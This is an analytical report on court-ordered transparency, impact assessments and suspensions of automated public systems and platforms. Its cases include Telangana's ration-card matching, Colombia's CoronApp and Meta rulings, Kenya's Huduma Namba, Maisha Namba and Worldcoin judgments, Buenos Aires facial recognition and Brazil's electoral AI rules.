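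There is little evidence that agencies have changed their practice. Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Declaration* (2026) records that the Agency for Territorial Renewal, citing the directive, declared that it uses no algorithmic systems. The agency took the duty seriously enough to answer, but complying is easiest for a body with nothing to disclose. There are many harder cases, since the ruling cites a count of at least 111 automated decision systems in Colombian public bodies, and *Caracterización de 125 Chatbots en el Sector Público Colombiano* (Castellanos-Sánchez, 2025) examined 125 government chatbots. The annual survey should be better evidence than isolated declarations, if agencies fill it in honestly.

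### What each kind of disclosure would reveal about ration cards

A court can order a deployer to disclose a system's existence, documentation, code, or error rates for different groups of people. Telangana's ration card software shows how much it matters which of these the court chooses.

| What the state discloses | What families would learn | What they still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| That the system exists | Software helped to cancel their cards, and which office runs it | How it works or how often it fails |
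| Documentation | Which databases it searches, what disqualifies a family and whether an official is supposed to check | Whether officials follow the documents |
| Source code | How the program compares names and addresses, and what it does with a match | How often it is wrong about real families |
| Error rates by group | How many entitled families lost their cards, and which groups lost most | Why it happened |

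Even the first kind has some value. Bismillah Bee had to know that the software had linked her husband to a car before she could look for the car's real owner. Documentation would also let a lawyer compare the state's written procedure with what officials had done to a client.

Even full disclosure of a system's code may not reveal wrongful exclusion, because errors can also depend on the data the system searches. In a hypothetical example, a matching program has a one in 100 million chance, *p*, of wrongly linking a family to any one car record that belongs to someone else. If the program searches *n* such records and each comparison is independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The program would wrongly link about 0.5 percent of families without a car to one if it searched 500,000 records, and about 5 percent if it searched five million. For families whose names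 are three times as common, so that *p* is three times as high, the 5 percent rises to about 14 percent.

The code is identical in all three cases, but the databases differ in size and in the names they contain, and someone who has only the code can't see those differences. The cut-off score may also be stored in a separate settings file, and so may the numerical weights of a model that learned from examples. Even with access to Telangana's software, Amnesty's researchers would have needed realistic records to audit it.

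Asking for the code made more sense for CoronApp than for a ration model. Upegui wanted to know how the government's app handled people's data, and a programmer can learn much of that by reading the code. A ration model does harm when ordinary-looking code runs on badly kept records.

Error rates address wrongful exclusion directly, but a judge has to specify which rate the state must disclose. Suppose a state has one million entitled families and 50,000 families that hold cards they should not have, and its software cancels the cards of 40,000 ineligible families and 10,000 entitled ones. The software has wronged one percent of entitled families, but a fifth of all cancellations are wrong. Both figures are accurate, so if the judge ordered only "the error rate", the state could report the one percent.

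An average error rate can also hide differences between groups. If 8,000 of those 10,000 entitled families belonged to a community of 100,000, that community's rate would be 8 percent, against roughly 0.2 percent for everyone else. Hyderabad's rates would be worth checking by religion, because the names that the software confused in Bee's case are common among Muslims. Nobody seems to have published figures showing whether Muslim families lost more cards.

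Often nobody has collected these figures. A right of access to information normally covers only what a body already holds, so a claimant may need a judge to order new checks as evidence or as part of the remedy. The checks need not be very large. If the true error rate were 20 percent, visiting a random sample of 1,000 families whose cards the state cancelled would give an estimate within about 2.5 percentage points of it 19 times out of 20. The state would need a similar sample for each group it wanted to compare. Telangana's 2022 checks were far larger but did not use a random sample.

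Colombia's guidelines are weak on disclosing how well a system performs. The disclosure lists from the Procuraduría General de la Nación and the Defensoría del Pueblo do not include error rates. The impact assessment must consider possible bias, but agencies make it before launch, when they can only estimate how the system will treat real applicants. Audits after launch are optional. An agency that carries one out must publish the results, but it can avoid disclosing problems by not doing an audit. The guidelines therefore fall short of the Constitutional Court's definition, under which people should be able to assess a system's performance.

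### Trade secrets and security

Telangana objected that its vendor, Posidex, had rights over the code, and the CoronApp ruling only partly answers that objection. A public body owned CoronApp's copyright, and copyright is not a ground for secrecy under Colombia's statute. The statute does protect trade secrets, so a private vendor's claim could pass the second part of the harm test. The agency would still have to prove a specific harm and show that it outweighed the public interest.

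The Corte Constitucional also described options between full secrecy and full disclosure. French authorities have released a program after removing commercially secret parts. In Italy, people have obtained software on condition that they do not reproduce it for profit. A public body can write disclosure terms into the contract when it buys a system, which is probably the easiest solution but comes too late for systems already in use. Canada lets vendors keep their code from the public, but the government may inspect it and people still get a meaningful explanation. That works less well when the government is accused of harming people with a system it deployed.

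Colombia's guidelines let agencies choose case by case between releasing code and explaining how a system reaches its decisions. Anyone who receives code must promise not to sell it, use it to cause harm, or "reproduce, distribute or present" it as their own. The last promise seems aimed at plagiarism, but a cautious agency could read it as forbidding a researcher to share the code with colleagues.

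Karisma (2025), a Colombian digital rights foundation, had warned in its comments on the draft that agencies commonly cite copyright, national security and trade secrets to refuse requests, and that their contracts with suppliers usually contain broad protections. In the final version, the article on exceptions mostly repeats the statutory harm test. The test is good, but Upegui had to litigate for more than four years to get an agency to meet it.

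One security objection is that attackers will study the code for weaknesses. The judges replied that a well-built app should survive inspection, and that friendly outsiders can find flaws too. This is persuasive for software that someone maintains, but less so for a neglected system in a low-capacity state, where attackers may find a flaw long before anyone fixes it. The judges partly dealt with this problem by ordering the authorities to secure users' data within the same period the ministry had to hand over the code. For a system still in use, a judge could reasonably allow longer.

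The other form of the objection is that people will game the system. The judges thought disclosure would do little harm to a robust system, and that people might even behave better if they knew the rules, for example by paying taxes on time to improve a credit score. That is too optimistic for fraud detection. A car owner who knew exactly how Telangana's software compares names could register the car under a spelling the software would miss. This is a reason to withhold the exact cut-off for a match, but hardly a reason to withhold the list of databases or the grounds for disqualification.

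Trade secrecy and security are weak reasons to withhold error rates. A competitor could not rebuild Posidex's product by knowing that a fifth of its matches were wrong, and the figure would not help a hacker. Error rates are therefore both the best evidence of wrongful exclusion and the easiest to disclose safely, provided that they are reported for groups large enough to keep individual families anonymous.

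### The order against Meta

Colombia's Constitutional Court applied constitutional rights against a foreign company in judgment T-256 of 12 June 2025. Instagram had deleted the account of Esperanza Gómez, a Colombian adult-film actress and influencer with more than five million followers. The judges found that Meta, which owns Instagram, had applied its rules opaquely and inconsistently, leaving up similar or more explicit posts by other influencers.

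Meta reproduced the orders on its Transparency Center page *Colombian Constitutional Court* (2026). It filed a compliance report on 6 April 2026. *Meta Submits a Report to the Constitutional Court Following the Ruling* (jhoanbaron, 2026), an article on the news site Colombia One, summarises the report.

| What the judges asked of Meta | Force and deadline | What Meta reported |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the ruling's conclusions | Order, 15 days | Published |
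| Open a visible electronic channel for notice of Colombian lawsuits | Order, 15 days | Opened |
| Revise Instagram's terms so that users who lose accounts know why, how long Meta keeps their data and how to appeal | Order, three months | Published guidance on contesting closures |
| Put its rules on adult nudity and sexual services in one place, in clear Spanish | Order, three months | Consolidated its terms and standards |
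| Report on compliance, in Spanish and English | Order, six months | Filed |
| Publish periodic reports on moderation decisions about Colombian users | Invitation, no deadline | Not confirmed |

The judges also urged Meta to clarify its rules on implied sexual content, its strike system and its use of people's conduct outside the platform. They ordered Meta to apply its rules consistently to Gómez's current account. They did not order Meta to restore the old account, because they considered the harm already done. They left any claim for damages to the civil courts.

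jhoanbaron counts the periodic reports among Meta's obligations, but the ruling's ninth item only invites the company to publish them. Meta therefore breaks no order by leaving them out. This is a significant gap, because the complaint was about unequal treatment. Clearer rules in Spanish amount to better documentation, and they will not show whether moderators apply those rules equally. Reports on Meta's decisions might, if they included successful appeals and compared similar accounts.

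Meta has complied under protest. It asked the full Constitutional Court to annul the judgment, and the motion was still pending on 6 April 2026. Meta says on its page that publishing the conclusions does not waive its rights under the motion, Colombian law or international law. Still, the company had not responded in the lower courts, according to jhoanbaron, and it now has a channel through which Colombian courts can notify it. The judges dismissed its local subsidiary, Facebook Colombia, as the wrong defendant, so if Meta stopped cooperating, a Colombian judge would have to enforce the orders against a company based in California.

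### Shutdown orders in India

India's Supreme Court had required a simpler kind of disclosure five years earlier. Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, challenged the communications blackout that the government had imposed on Jammu and Kashmir in August 2019. The government showed the judges only a sample of the orders behind it. In *Anuradha Bhasin v Union of India* (January 2020), the court held that authorities must publish every order suspending internet access, so that people affected can challenge it, and that they may not suspend access indefinitely.

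A shutdown order is a short document that officials have already written, and publishing it reveals no code or vendor secrets. Yet Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation reported in 2023 that 11 of the 18 states that had shut down the internet between January 2020 and December 2022 had not published their orders, so at most seven had complied. A parliamentary committee had found in 2021 that the central government kept no record of the states' shutdowns, so there was no official list to check the published orders against.

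The Colombian and Indian orders differed too much for Meta's better record to show that companies are more obedient than governments. The Colombian judges named one company, set dates and demanded a report, while the Indian judges gave a general instruction to officials across the country and closed the case. The Indian duty to publish also applied to governments during unrest, when they had most reason to avoid a challenge. An official who published nothing ran little risk, because someone would have to find out about the unpublished order and bring a new case.

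## Orders that stop a system until it is assessed

A deployer can usually keep its system running while it prepares court-ordered disclosures. To stop the system, a judge needs another ground, and the simplest is that the deployer skipped a step the law requires before launch, often an impact assessment. The judge then has to decide only whether the law required an assessment and whether the deployer did one, without ruling on whether the technology works. If a required assessment is missing, the judge halts the system until the deployer completes it.

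Kenyan judges have made several of these orders. Under section 31 of Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019, anyone planning to process personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk must first assess the planned processing. The assessment must describe the processing and its purpose, consider whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and measures to reduce them. Regulations from 2021 list high-risk operations, including processing biometric data and making automated decisions with legal or similar effects. That list would very probably cover software like Telangana's.

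### Huduma Namba

In 2018 Kenya's government began planning a single identity number for every resident, the Huduma Namba ("service number" in Swahili), backed by a national database. Officials collected personal and biometric data across the country in March 2019, before Kenya had a data protection statute. A group representing the Nubian minority, whose members have long struggled to get identity papers, challenged the scheme. In January 2020 three High Court judges held that collecting DNA and GPS coordinates was unconstitutional. They allowed the rest of the scheme to proceed on condition that the state first set up a working data protection framework.

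On 18 November 2020 Kenya's interior minister announced the rollout of the cards, although nobody had done an impact assessment. Katiba Institute, which litigates constitutional cases, and the legal scholar Yash Pal Ghai asked the High Court for judicial review. In *Republic v Mucheru, Cabinet Secretary Ministry of Information Communication and Technology* (2021), Judge Jairus Ngaah quashed the rollout decision and ordered the government to do an assessment before processing the data or issuing cards.

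The argument was mostly about whether the Act applied to data that officials had collected eight months before it took effect in November 2019. Ngaah held that it did, because the Act gave effect to a right to privacy that had been in the constitution since 2010. In his view, Section 31 put no new duty on the state.

This matters for countries without such a statute. A 2022 post on the law blog Afronomicslaw argued that the ruling could mean the human right to privacy itself obliges states to assess high-risk processing. If so, an Indian judge could derive the duty from *Puttaswamy*. But Ngaah made the remark to explain why an existing statute applied retroactively, and he took the content of the assessment from section 31. A judge relying only on a constitution would have to decide what an assessment contains and who must do one, and *Goswami* suggests that India's Supreme Court would be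 reluctant to do so. India's 2023 data statute will not help much, since it requires assessments only from data handlers that the government designates as significant.

The data commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, opposed the claim, saying the claimants should have complained to her office first. Ngaah accepted this objection against Ghai but not against Katiba Institute. Only a "data subject", a person whose data is at stake, can complain to the commissioner, so Katiba had no other remedy. Oddly, this meant an organisation with no data of its own could go straight to court but an affected individual could not.

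The order came after the government had spent heavily. Biometric Update's *Kenya’s digital ID ruled illegal until data protection impact assessment completed* puts the cost at 10 billion shillings, or about 90 million dollars, and says more than 10 million cards had been issued. The government asked the Court of Appeal to suspend the order, but three judges refused because the state was already complying and there was nothing left to suspend, according to The Standard's *Court dismisses plea to roll out Huduma Namba over data safety*.

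Huduma Namba never fully resumed. Kenyans elected a new president in August 2022, and his government replaced the programme with one of its own. The court order probably weakened Huduma Namba, but the change of government might have ended it anyway. There seems to be no published assessment, and no public account of officials redesigning anything because of one. Section 31 does not require deployers to publish their assessments, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether an assessment was serious or a formality.

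### Maisha Namba

The replacement, Maisha Namba ("life number"), combined a chip card, a digital identity, a permanent personal number and a national population register. The government decided to launch it on 1 November 2023. On 5 December Judge John Chigiti halted all four parts until the project complied with the Data Protection Act, as Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba* reports. Katiba Institute was again among the claimants. They again complained that there had been no assessment, which officials had evidently not done before the launch despite losing the Huduma case.

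Chigiti lifted the halt in February 2024 and moved the case to the court's constitutional division. By then 600,000 people were waiting for new or replacement identity cards, according to Biometric Update's *Maisha Namba issuance to resume as Kenyan High Court lifts injunction*.

The second halt was shorter, lasting 18 days. Haki na Sheria, a rights group, told the High Court about a government circular of 22 July 2024 announcing mass biometric enrolment. On 25 July Judge Lawrence Mugambi stopped the rollout, reasoning that the damage would be difficult to undo if the court later found the scheme unconstitutional (Biometric Update, *Kenyan high court pauses national digital ID for third time*). He lifted the order on 12 August, saying that stopping the process was no longer in the public interest (The Star, *Court rescinds earlier orders blocking maisha namba rollout*, 2024). The government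 had shown him that suspending registration directly hurt a large number of Kenyans, according to TV47's *Win for state as court allows Maisha Namba roll out to continue* (2024).

The programme has since continued. As far as press reports show, neither judge lifted a halt because he had read an assessment and found it adequate. The first halt was imposed because an assessment was missing and lifted while people were waiting for cards, so it is hard to credit the assessment with any change to the system.

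The halt on Maisha Namba stopped the printing of all identity cards, apparently because the government had stopped making the old kind. Kenyans need an identity card to vote, open a bank account or register a phone line, and those waiting for a first card had no substitute. A government can exploit this by retiring an old service before anyone challenges the new one, then telling the judge that a halt would leave people with nothing. A judge could respond by ordering officials to keep issuing the old card in the meantime, but that only works if they still have the equipment.

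If a judge suspends a system that cancels ration cards, like Telangana's, families keep their food while officials assess it, and the state bears the cost of any fraud. The case for an interim order is therefore much stronger against a system that takes benefits away than against one that provides something people need.

### The Worldcoin judgment

Worldcoin, which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alex Blania co-founded in 2019, pays people in its own cryptocurrency to have their eyes scanned. A device called the Orb photographs the face and irises so that the person can later prove online that they are human. Kenyans queued for scans in shopping malls and at a Nairobi conference centre in mid-2023. More than 350,000 signed up within a week, about a quarter of Worldcoin's users worldwide, according to *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary by CIPIT, a law centre at Strathmore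 University in Nairobi.

Judge Roselyne Aburili of the High Court of Kenya decided *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025) on 5 May 2025. The claimants, who sued in August 2023, were Katiba Institute, the Law Society of Kenya, the Kenya Human Rights Commission, the International Commission of Jurists and the African Center for Open Governance. Five of the nine respondents were private companies: Tools for Humanity's American and German arms, the Worldcoin Foundation in the Cayman Islands, World Assets in the British Virgin Islands, and Platinum De Plus, a Kenyan firm that said it had only done marketing. The other four were public authorities, including the data commissioner, who this time supported the claimants.

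Her office had known about the scanning for more than a year before the queues formed.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | The commissioner's office discovers that Tools for Humanity is collecting sensitive data and sending it abroad |
| 17 June 2022 | The company's lawyers submit an impact assessment |
| 23 June 2022 | The office tells the company to restrict processing for 60 days or until it shows a lawful basis, whichever is later |
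| 14 September 2022 | The lawyers reply that their clients will go ahead |
| 15 September 2022 | The office registers the German company as a data controller |
| 30 May 2023 | The office orders both companies to stop collecting |
| 2 August 2023 | Kenyan authorities suspend Worldcoin's operations |
| 14 August 2023 | A High Court judge bars any further collection or use of the data |
| 5 September 2023 | The office cancels both companies' registrations |
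| 5 May 2025 | Aburili orders deletion within seven days |

In *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner v Tools for Humanity Corporation (Worldcoin)* (2024), the commissioner asked the High Court of Kenya to make the companies preserve the data for investigators. Another judge, Kanyi Kimondo, granted the request but criticised the office's "laxity" and called its late cancellation and enforcement notice a "poor stratagem to cover-up the negligence".

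The companies told Aburili that the claimants had no standing and should have gone to the commissioner. She ruled that Kenya's broad rule on standing covered the claimants and that, as Ngaah had held in the Huduma case, the complaints procedure was closed to organisations. Platinum De Plus also argued that judicial review applies only to public bodies. Aburili held that courts can also make review orders against a private company that performs a public function or violates constitutional rights.

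Unlike the Huduma officials, the companies had produced an assessment. They said they had submitted it in June 2022 and updated it in September 2023, and that the claimants had not identified any flaw in it. The commissioner's office had found many flaws. It said the contracts between the companies and the legal basis for the processing were unclear, and it doubted the consent to sending data abroad. Aburili addressed the assessment in one sentence, writing that the evidence clearly showed the companies had failed to do one "as required", and she said she relied on the commissioner's detailed account.

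The two-question test therefore works well only when no assessment exists. Once a deployer has filed one, someone has to judge its quality, and Aburili could leave that to a regulator whose staff had read it. A court in a country with no such regulator would have to appoint an expert or accept the document without checking it. Aburili's order also forbids the companies to rely on an "inadequate" assessment, which blocks the easiest evasion, but she did not say what would make one adequate.

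### Consent bought with tokens

Each person who gave an iris scan received 25 tokens, worth about 7,000 shillings or 50 dollars. The companies said people had taken part voluntarily and no conventional money had changed hands. Kenyan law requires consent to be free, specific and informed, and Aburili held that this consent met none of these requirements.

Two of her reasons are strong. Investigators from several agencies had found that some Worldcoin staff installed the app on people's phones and accepted the terms for them, so those users had arguably not consented. The company's form also used a single consent to cover several uses, including training AI models on iris images and sending data to other countries, but the regulations require separate consent for each.

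Her reasoning about the payment is looser. She wrote that poor people "might feel" they had to agree to get the reward, and concluded from this that consent was not free. Taken literally, that reasoning would also rule out paying volunteers in a medical study for blood samples. She had better support in the regulations, under which consent is not free if withdrawing it leaves the person worse off. Nation's *Worldcoin* describes the ruling as a rejection of "paid consent" in general, but the order forbids only consent obtained with Worldcoin's cryptocurrency, so a rival offering cash could argue that its case is different.

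Aburili also found that the companies had sent data abroad without showing that it would be protected, had used the Orb without the approval required for communications equipment, and had started collecting before they registered. She then made three orders against the five companies:

- They may not collect, process or transfer Kenyans' Orb data without an adequate assessment, or with consent induced by the cryptocurrency, and the three unregistered companies must register first.
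- Their earlier decision to collect, process or transfer the data is void.
- They must permanently erase the biometric data they had collected with the Orb within seven days, under the commissioner's supervision.

She refused to order the government to write guidelines on the commercial use of personal data within 12 months, because the commissioner had shown that work on them was under way. This left the general problem unresolved, but the orders against Worldcoin were precise enough for anyone to see whether the companies had obeyed.

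### How long deletion took

The seven days ended on 12 May 2025. Kagonye's *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans* (2026) reports that Kassait told a parliamentary committee that month that her office had engaged with Worldcoin about deletion. Nation reports that her officials had travelled to Germany by November to oversee the deletion, and that the High Court then gave her office seven days to confirm publicly that it had done so. The office's public notice is dated 20 January 2026, 260 days after the judgment. Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026) reports that the notice followed a compliance audit.

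The deletion probably took about six months, and public confirmation took more than eight. The order had allowed seven days, though the rest of the case moved even more slowly. Katiba Institute, which had reason to complain if the companies were holding anything back, praised the commissioner's office for ensuring full compliance.

The public has to take the deletion largely on trust. The office that confirmed it had also registered the German company a day after the company's lawyers announced their defiance. The office wrote in its notice that the company "has deleted all biometric data previously collected from Kenyan citizens", but it is hard to tell from this how officials checked for copies. The officials went to Germany, but in September 2023 Tools for Humanity's chief legal officer had written that the iris codes were in the United States and the face and iris images were in Italy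 or South Africa. The company may have moved the data to Germany after that, or managed it from there.

Any AI models that the company trained on the images would also keep what they had learned after the images were deleted. The consent form allowed such training. Aburili ordered the companies to erase personal biometric data but did not mention models, so it remains unclear what happened to any that were trained. In some settlements, the United States Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, has made companies destroy algorithms they built with improperly obtained data. A future Kenyan claimant could ask for the same.

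### Facial recognition in Buenos Aires

In April 2019 the city of Buenos Aires began using facial recognition to compare people passing its street and subway cameras with a national fugitive list of about 40,000 entries. ODIA, an Argentine group that works on law and technology, challenged the system in 2020 through an amparo. That October the city's legislature passed a law authorizing the system. The law allowed police to search only for people wanted by a court, and it required a legislative commission to monitor the system and the ombudsman to audit it.

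This case began like the Kenyan ones, with safeguards that existed on paper, but the judges also had evidence of possible misuse. Judge Roberto Gallardo suspended the system in April 2022 after learning that the city's security ministry had requested biometric data from the national identity registry more than nine million times. The city said it also used the registry for other purposes, which is plausible because the number of requests alone does not show what officials did with the data. A more damaging finding was that the system included about 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list.

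In September 2022 another judge, Elena Liberatori, held that the city had acted unconstitutionally by introducing the system without the required oversight. An appeal court agreed in April 2023. It allowed the city to restart the system once the oversight bodies were working, and asked for tests of whether the software treated some groups worse than others. Such a measurement of a system that has already been used is harder to fake than the advance risk assessment that Kenya's section 31 requires of deployers. The system was apparently still off at the end of 2024, more than two years after Gallardo's order. This was a loss for the city, which had credited the cameras with the capture of some 1,700 wanted people.

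The judges also knew about people whom the police had stopped by mistake. In 2019 officers detained Guillermo Ibarrola for six days over a robbery in Bahía Blanca, a city hundreds of kilometres away. The software had recognised him correctly, but someone had entered his identity number on a warrant for another man with almost the same name, so testing the software alone would not have revealed the error.

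### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa's government lost a case over how it checks applicants for the Social Relief of Distress grant. The judge objected to the checks themselves, so there was no missing document the government could supply afterwards. The grant, which began during the pandemic, pays adults with almost no income 370 rand (about 20 dollars) a month. People can apply only online. The social security agency automatically checks each application against government databases, and asks the banks every month whether more than 624 rand has gone into the person's account.

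The Institute for Economic Justice, a research group, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign, challenged these rules. Their evidence was about results and did not require access to any code. Some of the databases were out of date, so a person could look employed long after losing a job. The bank check treated any deposit as income, including a loan or a relative's contribution to a funeral. Appellants could not submit new evidence, so officials reviewed the same faulty data again. The threshold had also stayed at the 2021 food poverty line while prices rose.

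On 23 January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria ruled for the claimants on nearly every point. He held that the online-only rule and the reliance on these automated checks were unlawful, and that income should mean money a person receives regularly, such as from work. The government said it would appeal. In South Africa, an application for leave to appeal normally suspends a judgment, so the ruling did not by itself result in any payments.

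A claimant can win a missing-assessment case by proving one fact, that no assessment was done, but the deployer can then produce the document and relaunch the same system. Twala's ruling required much more evidence, and the government could not comply by producing a document, because it would have to stop counting a sister's gift as a salary. Fairer checks would also mean paying more people, which gave the government a strong reason to appeal, whereas Kenya's Huduma order had required only an assessment that officials were already doing.

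### Companies with no office in the country

*Blow to Worldcoin as court orders deletion of data*, in The Standard, reports that while Worldcoin was under investigation, Kenya's committee on computer crime told members of Parliament that the country could not compel the company to obey because it had no physical offices there. The committee turned out to be too pessimistic, partly because of how the companies defended themselves. They hired a Nairobi law firm, filed evidence and argued their case, and only in their closing submissions objected that the claimants should have served the papers abroad with the court's permission. High Court of Kenya rules require permission for that, but Aburili held that the claimants had validly served the companies' agents in Kenya, and that the companies had in any case given up the objection by taking part.

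Daniel Motaung, a South African, had reviewed violent Facebook posts in Nairobi for Sama, a contractor. In May 2022 he sued Sama and Meta, alleging exploitation and psychological harm. Meta objected at the start that it neither resides nor trades in Kenya and that the employment court had no power over it. In February 2023 Judge Jacob Gakeri kept Meta in the case. He could have dismissed the claim because of faulty service, but he gave Motaung a chance to serve the papers properly.

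After Sama gave up content moderation in early 2023 and announced about 260 redundancies, a larger group of more than 180 moderators sued Sama, Meta and the contractor that was to take over the work. A judge ruled that April that they could sue Meta, and in June issued provisional orders treating it as their real employer. Meta appealed in both this case and Motaung's, and the Court of Appeal dismissed its appeals on 20 September 2024. It had taken Motaung two years and four months to establish that a Kenyan court could hear his claim. By the end of 2024, a psychiatrist at Nairobi's main public hospital had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of the moderators. That is substantial evidence of harm, though the claimants' lawyers had arranged the examinations and Meta could dispute what caused the illness.

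The case about Ethiopia went further because it concerned deaths in another country. Abrham Meareg's father, a chemistry professor, was shot dead outside his home in Bahir Dar in November 2021 after Facebook posts identified him and called for violence. In December 2022 Meareg sued Meta in Nairobi, together with Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty researcher, and Katiba Institute. They want Meta to change how its algorithm promotes hateful posts, hire more moderators for the region and set up compensation funds of roughly two billion dollars. They connect the case to Kenya through moderators in Nairobi, who were responsible for Ethiopian content. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it. On 3 April 2025 the High Court held that it could hear the case, again more than two years after filing.

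None of these cases seems to have reached a judgment on the merits, whereas Aburili decided the Worldcoin case within 21 months of the application. This is partly because the Data Protection Act set out exactly what Worldcoin should have done, while no Kenyan statute sets out how a platform must rank posts about a war. A judge could easily write an order halting Facebook's algorithm until the company has assessed it, but would first have to find a legal duty to assess it. Section 31 of the Act might supply one, because the algorithm processes personal data on a huge scale, although the complaint is about violence rather than data protection.

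A claimant who wins may then have to enforce the order abroad. American courts regularly enforce foreign judgments for money but seldom enforce foreign orders to change how a business operates. In practice, a Kenyan judge's leverage would depend on what the company has to lose in Kenya. Worldcoin had to meet the court's conditions before it could return to Kenya, which had supplied a quarter of its users. In Colombia, Meta filed a compliance report while contesting the judgment, but rewriting a clause of Instagram's terms costs far less than changing a ranking algorithm. A company can also move the work to another country. In 2025 journalists found people moderating Meta's content for a contractor in Accra, Ghana, beyond the reach of the Kenyan employment court.

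## Rules written by judges when there is no statute

Kenyan judges could halt Huduma Namba because a statute required an impact assessment. Where no statute sets such a duty, a few courts have written their own rules, usually to apply until the legislature acts. The model is *Vishaka v State of Rajasthan* (1997), in which India's Supreme Court issued binding guidelines on sexual harassment at work. Parliament did not replace them until 2013.

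### Sixteen years of interim rules

Bhanwari Devi worked for a women's development programme run by the Rajasthan government and had tried to stop a child marriage in her village. In 1992 she reported that five men had gang-raped her in revenge. Women's groups, including one called Vishaka, petitioned the Supreme Court that year to protect working women in general. A trial court acquitted the men of rape in 1995, while the petition was pending. No Indian statute at the time defined sexual harassment at work or required employers to prevent it.

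The judges derived workplace rules from the constitution in four steps:

1. Sexual harassment breaches a woman's rights to equality, to practise her occupation and to live with dignity.
2. Article 32 empowers the Supreme Court to issue directions to enforce those rights, and where there is no statute, the directions can be general guidelines.
3. The content can come from a treaty that India has ratified, in this case the UN convention on discrimination against women, provided no Indian law contradicts it.
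4. Article 141 makes the law that the Supreme Court declares binding on every other court, so judges must apply the guidelines until Parliament legislates.

Later benches have often also relied on Article 142, the power to do "complete justice". Issuing guidelines is the contentious step, because they apply to people who were never in court, whereas a direction normally settles a dispute between the parties.

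The guidelines defined sexual harassment and required employers to forbid it, discipline offenders and set up a complaints committee. The committee needed a woman as its head, women as at least half its members, and an outside member who knew the subject. The Solicitor General helped draft the guidelines and agreed to them on the government's behalf.

The guidelines helped some women whose cases reached court. In *Apparel Export Promotion Council v A. K. Chopra* (1999), the Supreme Court relied on them to restore the dismissal of a chairman's private secretary who had harassed a typist. But they provided for no inspectors and no fines for employers who ignored them, and nobody seems to have counted how many employers nationwide set up committees.

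The limited evidence suggests that many did not. Fifteen years after *Vishaka*, the Supreme Court found in *Medha Kotwal Lele v Union of India* (2012) that several states had still not changed their civil service rules to give the committees' findings effect. As governments, they had the least excuse for not knowing the law. The court gave them two more months to make the changes.

The statute has had similar trouble, so the problem is probably not that judges wrote the earlier rules. The statute kept the complaints committees and added a fine of up to 50,000 rupees for employers without one. In a 2015 survey by the accountants EY and the business federation FICCI, 36 percent of Indian companies had not complied. In 2023 the Supreme Court complained about a newspaper's finding that 16 of 30 national sports federations lacked a proper committee. Both the judges' rules and the statute are probably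 weak because no official checks whether employers comply. If Indian judges wrote a rule that no ration card may lapse because of a software match without notice to the family, someone like Bismillah Bee would have a clear legal claim, but many food offices might ignore the rule until someone sued.

### Brazil's electoral tribunal

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court runs the country's elections, writes the detailed rules for them and hears the disputes that follow. It has seven judges, three of whom also sit on the Supreme Federal Court. Congress gave it rule-making power through the electoral code and the 1997 elections law, so it does not have to derive that power from the constitution as the *Vishaka* judges did. But Brazil had no statute about AI in campaigns. *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras* (Santano, 2025), a study of the 2024 municipal elections,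 describes the court's rules as a response to that gap.

The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral issued the rules in February 2024 with *Resolução nº 23.732* and extended them in 2026 with *Resolução nº 23.755*.

| Subject | Rules of 2024 | Added in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Campaign material made or altered with AI must say so and name the technology | Platforms that sell political promotion must give advertisers a field to declare AI use |
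| Deepfakes | No synthetic audio or video that creates or alters a person's face or voice to help or harm a candidate, even with consent | No new AI content showing candidates or public figures from 72 hours before the vote to 24 hours after it, even if labelled |
| Chatbots | A campaign's bot may not pose as the candidate | AI services may not rank or recommend candidates, even if the user asks |
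| Platforms | Must assess their effect on the election, and share liability if they do not remove unlabelled AI content at once | Must file a compliance plan with measurable indicators, and remove copies of banned content without a new order |
| Proof | No special rule | A judge may make the defendant prove that content is lawful if the accuser would find manipulation too hard to prove |

Minor edits such as improving a picture's quality need no label. Like Colombia's harm test, the rule on proof is meant to put the burden on the side that has the information, which here is the campaign that made the video.

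A candidate who uses a deepfake can lose their registration or, after winning, their seat. That penalty is far heavier than anything in *Vishaka*, and it is open to a legal objection. Article 105 of the elections law lets the tribunal issue instructions but forbids it to restrict rights or create sanctions that the law does not contain. Judge Nunes Marques, who drafted the 2026 rules, quoted Article 105 in his vote with an ellipsis in place of those limits. The best answer to the objection is that the tribunal invented no penalty, because its resolution classifies a deepfake as an abuse of political power and a misuse of the media, for which another statute already removes people from office. But the tribunal can then attach the heaviest penalty in electoral law to new conduct by classifying that conduct as an existing offense.

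The judges had to reinterpret the deepfake ban in the middle of the 2026 campaign. Read literally, it covered any synthetic voice or moving image of a person, "living, deceased or fictitious", even an obvious cartoon. The judges met behind closed doors on 18 August to agree on an approach (Richter, *TSE debate combate a deepfake nas eleições*, 2026). Their ruling two weeks later could affect more than 50 pending cases, including disputes over simulated endorsements and invented opinion polls (Jornal de Brasília, *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações*, 2026). They decided that content is a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to pass for a genuine recording, and that the ban applies only to electoral propaganda (Meio News, *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular*, 2026).

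A legislature would probably not have corrected its own rule so quickly. The narrower reading also makes more sense, since a cartoon is unlikely to mislead voters. But candidates had already planned and published material under the broader text, and they learned what it meant about a month before the 4 October election.

### What the Brazilian rules achieved

Electoral judges have used the rules often. *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* (Correio do Povo, 2026) reports that a research centre and the legal search company Jusbrasil counted 403 deepfake decisions by electoral courts since 2020, with a rise of 356 percent in 2026. They made the count before the October vote, and there seems to be no count yet for the whole election.

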